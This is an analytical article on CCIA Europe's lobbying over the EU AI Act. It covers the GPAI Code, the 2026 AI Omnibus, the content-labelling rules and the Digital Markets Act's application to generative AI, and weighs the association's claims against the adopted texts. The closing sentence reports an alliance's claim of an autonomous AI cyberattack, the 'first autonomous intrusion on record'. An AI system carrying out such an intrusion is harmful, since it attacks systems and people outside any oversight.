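Strand Partners' *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential in the Digital Decade* (2024), which Amazon Web Services commissioned, reaches €3.4 trillion by adding two estimates. The larger, €2.8 trillion, comes from an earlier study for the same company and covers the gains from meeting the EU's 2030 targets for digital skills, infrastructure, government and business (Amazon, *Digital transformation can grow EU economy by 2.8 trillion euros*). The other €600 billion, less than a fifth of the total, comes from faster adoption of AI.

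Digital Watch's *EU firms embrace AI, paving the way for 'Digital Decade' goals* made the same mistake before CCIA Europe, presenting the figures as something "the EU anticipates". The European Commission's page on its plan for AI doesn't list €3.4 trillion among its key figures.

Even the €600 billion is uncertain. It assumes that AI adoption keeps growing by 32% a year, from a base of 33% of businesses in 2023, whereas the Commission's page puts adoption at 13.5% of EU companies. The two figures probably use different definitions of adoption, but the gap is large. Amazon's *AI adoption forecast to unleash €600 billion growth in Europe's economy* reports that Strand Partners also named the shortage of digital skills as the biggest barrier, while 21% of businesses cited compliance and legal uncertainty. A pause in the AI Act would not have addressed the skills shortage.

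### Whether signing was a bad deal

On 10 July de Champris said that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an unsigned post about the third draft on CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, gives the reasoning. Every provider must obey the Act, but if the Code goes further, companies that sign take on work that their competitors can avoid, and will have little reason to sign.

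Staying out of the Code is not clearly the better choice for a company, because it is uncertain exactly what the Act requires. In the same July statement, de Champris described the Act as "badly in need of clear guidance". A company that stays out has to work out for itself what an adequate evaluation looks like and then persuade the AI Office. It may still be judged against the Code, since the Commission sees the Code as the benchmark for compliance, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which also suggests that staying out has drawbacks.

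Most large Western developers signed the code. Euronews counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including those five and Anthropic. An older copy of the Commission's page listed 28 names. The eight that have since disappeared were lesser-known organisations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Apple is not on the list.

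De Champris's warning of December 2024 therefore mostly did not come true. It was conditional on "major improvements", and one could argue that the drafters made them. But he saw only limited progress in March and still called the burden disproportionate in July, so by his own account the companies signed a code that had not improved enough. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version had come closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but it still worried about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets, much as de Champris had. Signing shows only that a company preferred the Code to the alternative. A year later, OpenAI was publicly explaining how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

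### How the press used the July statement

Stieffatre's article for Agence Europe named de Champris only when quoting him on the disadvantage to signatories. It attributed the rest of his criticism to CCIA Europe or "the lobby", and described the association as representing "large, mainly American, digital companies". It left out his request for more time and his one concession, that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures "for greater clarity".

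Andrews, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, kept both. She also named de Champris as the source throughout and placed him after the MEPs who thought the Code too weak, which showed readers that it had critics on both sides. But she didn't say whom CCIA Europe represents, whereas Agence Europe explained this before naming him.

Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements* wrongly reported that de Champris had called the Code "a regulatory framework rushed through political negotiations". In his statement, he used those words to describe the AI Act.

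## AI Act amendments, content labelling and competition law, from late 2025

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which offered much of the delay CCIA Europe had sought with its "stop-the-clock" call in June. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. Parliament and the Council soon agreed to postpone these duties. De Champris therefore concentrated on the rules for marking and labelling AI-generated content, where the association got much less of what it wanted.

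### What CCIA Europe asked for and what it got

CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI*, published in January 2026, makes eight recommendations, the first two about when the Act's high-risk duties should start. The Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It also wanted the power to bring these dates forward by deciding that the necessary standards and guidance were ready, after which companies would have six months to comply for listed uses and twelve for products. CCIA Europe thought this left businesses too uncertain and asked for the same two dates without that power.

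This was a change from June 2025, when the association wanted the rules to wait until the standards existed. The Commission's mechanism tied the rules to the standards in this way. The two dates were already the latest on which the duties could start, so fixing them could only delay the duties. Businesses gain a date they can plan for, but if the standards are ready early in 2027, people applying for jobs or loans will still wait until December for the protection.

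CCIA Europe's other request about dates was for twelve extra months to comply with Article 50 of the Act, which requires AI-generated content to be marked and labelled from 2 August 2026. The Commission had offered six months, only for marking and only to generative systems already on the market. CCIA Europe wanted the extension to cover labelling and new systems too.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The table compares the association's main requests with the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and with a summary of the deal from Inside Privacy (2026),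 the law firm Covington's blog.

| CCIA Europe's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for the high-risk duties | Granted, with the dates it wanted |
| Twelve more months for marking and labelling, for all systems | Four more months, for marking only, and only for systems already on the market |
| Freedom to choose a body other than the Commission for checks before release | The Commission is responsible for the checks but may delegate them |
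| Wider permission to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Granted where strictly necessary, with safeguards |
| No binding duty on companies to ensure their staff understand AI | Companies keep a softer duty to support staff training |
| Compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to count as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity rules | The AI Act now repeats a more limited rule from the Cyber Resilience Act |
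| Relief for smaller firms to cover all companies | Relief now reaches somewhat larger firms, but lower fine ceilings still depend on size |

### His statements on the vote and the deal

In March 2026, when two parliamentary committees adopted their negotiating position, de Champris called for a quick agreement. In a CCIA Europe statement, he said a 12-month grace period was "crucial to show that the EU values innovation over red tape".

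In CCIA Europe's response to the deal in May, he sharply criticised the outcome, saying it was "disappointing to see so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results" and that there was a "glaring gap" between promises of simplification and the result. This was too harsh, because the association's first recommendation had succeeded in full and companies with listed high-risk systems had gained 16 months. He didn't mention the postponement in his quotation, but the association called it "the bare minimum" in the text above.

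He had better reason to be disappointed about the grace period. Under the new Article 111(4), providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. EUbusiness described this as three months, but the regulation's preamble gives four, which fits the dates. Lawmakers had thus shortened the six months proposed by the Commission instead of doubling them. New systems had to comply from release, and the deadline for labelling was not extended.

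CCIA Europe nonetheless overstated the problem when it said in May that developers and deployers (those who use AI systems professionally) would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August". This was fair for new systems and for labelling, but it left out the extra four months that the deal gave existing systems.

The association also complained that negotiators had kept a registration duty which the Commission wanted to abolish. The duty applies to providers that use the exemption for listed systems without significant risk. The January paper didn't ask for its removal, presumably because the Commission had already proposed abolishing it. Lawmakers removed two of the items providers must submit but called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They had good reason to keep it, because without a register authorities would have to discover an exempt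 system before they could check the provider's reasoning.

### The case against delay

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blamed lobbying by large technology companies for the amendments. Delaying the high-risk duties also exempts more systems from them. Under Article 111(2), the duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a single unit sold lawfully before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model.

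A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the duties, as long as it made no major changes to the design. Each month of delay allows more systems to avoid the duties in this way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The size of the problem depends on how often companies redesign their products and how many updates regulators treat as significant. AI products change quickly, so most may not stay exempt for long.

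There was also a strong case for some delay. The standards and many national authorities were still missing, so companies would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing whether regulators would accept the result. But that isn't a reason for systems launched during the delay to stay exempt afterwards. Lawmakers could have delayed the rules and then applied them to everything on the market.

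### Marking, labelling and "banner blindness"

Article 50 requires marks that software can read and labels that people can see. Providers of generative systems must mark their output, for example with a watermark or metadata, and offer a way to detect the mark. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

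De Champris commented on these rules on 11 December 2025, the day after the European AI Roundtable met to discuss them. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025), he warned that excessive labelling could cause "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see everywhere. If everything needed a label, "from simple spell-checked emails to photos with a filter", labels would "lose all meaning".

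The general worry is sensible, since a warning on every picture would tell people very little. His examples were less convincing. The Act never required visible labels on all AI-assisted content, and it already exempted tools that only help with "standard editing" or don't substantially alter the user's input. Invisible marks also can't cause banner blindness. But work on drafting a code of practice on Article 50 had begun only the month before, and he may have feared that the drafters would read these exemptions narrowly.

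The final code came out on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, like the GPAI Code, and has one section on marking and another on labelling. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that it adds no obligations to those in the Act and that separate guidelines explain which content the rules cover. Whether the rules cover his two examples therefore depends on the guidelines, which the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July.

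A spell-checked email needs neither a mark nor a label, because the guidelines exempt spellchecking, grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. If an AI system writes the email, or rewrites it so heavily that its style and meaning change, the system's provider must mark the text. The sender still wouldn't have to label an ordinary private email, because it isn't published to inform the public.

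A photo filter that changes someone's body shape or skin colour, or replaces their face, requires a mark. Minor changes to colour, contrast or sharpness are exempt, as are removing red-eye and blurring faces. The photo needs a visible label only if it is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles something real and would falsely appear authentic, and was made in a professional capacity. Private individuals don't have to label the deepfakes they post on social media.

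In ordinary cases, the rules therefore exempt both of his examples. They are also close to part of what the law professor Joan Barata recommended in a study that CCIA Europe presented at the Roundtable. Barata wanted to exempt spell checkers, image cropping and common audio edits, and the guidelines exempt all three, at least where the changes are minor. But he also wanted the code to cover only systems with a real risk of impersonation or deception, whereas the marking duty applies to most systems that generate text, images, audio or video.

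The Commission also uses the term "banner blindness" in its guidelines, but about a different duty, telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. It expects one prominent notice at the start to be enough in most cases. This shows that the Commission took the concern seriously, but not that it got the idea from de Champris.

#### Technology and time

De Champris also asked for flexible technical requirements, because rigid ones could soon be out of date. Experts at the Roundtable had pointed out that a watermark must be hard to remove and easy for other companies' systems to detect, and that no single technique achieved both. The guidelines largely meet his request. Providers may combine techniques and don't have to use solutions not yet on the market. Until common detection standards exist, they can use their own detection tools, as long as these work with other providers' tools.

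Signatories of the code still commit to making marks as hard to remove as possible, testing them before a system goes on sale, training staff and documenting the whole process (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

Text is the hardest type of content to mark. In January, CCIA Europe had asked lawmakers to postpone the duty to mark text until effective methods existed, and in any event to exempt computer code, because marks could damage it. That duty went ahead, but the guidelines exclude source code and very short outputs such as image captions.

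De Champris's complaints about timing were justified. CCIA Europe had predicted in December that companies would get the code at best two months before the rules applied. They got it 53 days before, and the guidelines only 13 days before. A provider launching a new image generator in August had little time to build a marking system that followed the guidelines.

De Champris asked for the same extension for marking and labelling, but his argument didn't show that everyone needed another year. It was strongest for marking by new systems and weakest for labelling. Providers of existing systems had almost six months between the publication of the code and their December deadline. Labelling a deepfake is also much simpler than designing a watermark that survives editing, and the code supplies an EU icon for labels. A 12-month grace period for all systems would have let deepfakes circulate without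 compulsory marks or labels until August 2027.

### Generative AI and the Digital Markets Act

In June 2026 de Champris took a position on the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, whereas under ordinary competition law an authority investigates a company's conduct after the event. It applies to "core platform services", such as search engines and app stores, run by companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta are gatekeepers and CCIA members, so the association has a direct interest in how far the DMA extends.

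De Champris argued that generative AI is "a general-purpose technology, not a separate service category", and that authorities should deal with competition problems case by case. He accepted that the DMA already covers AI when a company builds it into a designated service. His statement accompanied *The Taxonomy Trap*, a study by Professor Thibault Schrepel that CCIA Europe commissioned. The association's press release, *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’* (Peters, 2026), summarises three mismatches that Schrepel found between the law and the technology.

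The DMA is based on the assumption that data stays within a particular service. AI developers use data to train a model, adapt it, produce answers and retain information from earlier conversations. A rule against combining data from two services is hard to apply once a model has been trained on data from both.

It also assumes stable access points, such as an app store through which developers reach their customers. An AI agent chooses which websites and tools to connect to while it carries out a task, so a regulator may have no fixed access point to keep open.

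The last mismatch concerns self-preferencing, when a platform favours its own products. The DMA's rules on this deal with rankings of existing items, such as search results, but a generative system writes a new answer, which may contain no ranking.

These difficulties are a strong argument against applying the present rules unchanged, but a weaker one against having any advance rules for AI. An agent that chooses a shop on a user's behalf may have more power over businesses than an app store, and a chatbot can favour its owner's product in a single sentence. Lawmakers could write rules for such conduct.

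Schrepel also warned that extending the DMA's present rules to generative AI would treat competitors unequally, because a company with great market power in AI but no designated platform would have no obligations. A new category for generative AI could cover such companies. Schrepel objects that it would quickly become outdated. That is a reason to draft the category broadly and review it often, though frequent revision would leave businesses less certain of the rules. The DMA already lists virtual assistants, so the Commission may be able to cover some chatbots without a new category.

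The best argument for using the DMA is speed. According to its preamble, competition law applies only after the event and requires extensive investigation of complex facts. The Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in 2010, reached a decision in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. If a few companies came to dominate AI assistants during a case that long, a fine would not easily bring their competitors back. Schrepel answers that generative AI markets are still highly dynamic and that customers are not locked in. If he is right, regulators can wait, but they would need to notice quickly when that changed.

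De Champris's statement closely follows the study's conclusions. Because CCIA Europe paid for the study, the similarity adds little independent support to his position. The arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone them. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information and access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission (2026) says its AI Office had already spent a year in technical talks with the providers of the most advanced models about how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

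The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model. CCIA Europe had welcomed this centralisation in January, since it spares companies from dealing with many national authorities. But the AI Office can also inspect these companies' premises, seal their records and impose daily penalties.

De Champris has made no known public statement on these powers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which had earlier asked to delay the Act's enforcement, criticised the EU for doing too little. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes its complaint that Europe had responded with "silence" to a cyberattack, days before the powers began, that the alliance called the first autonomous intrusion on record.
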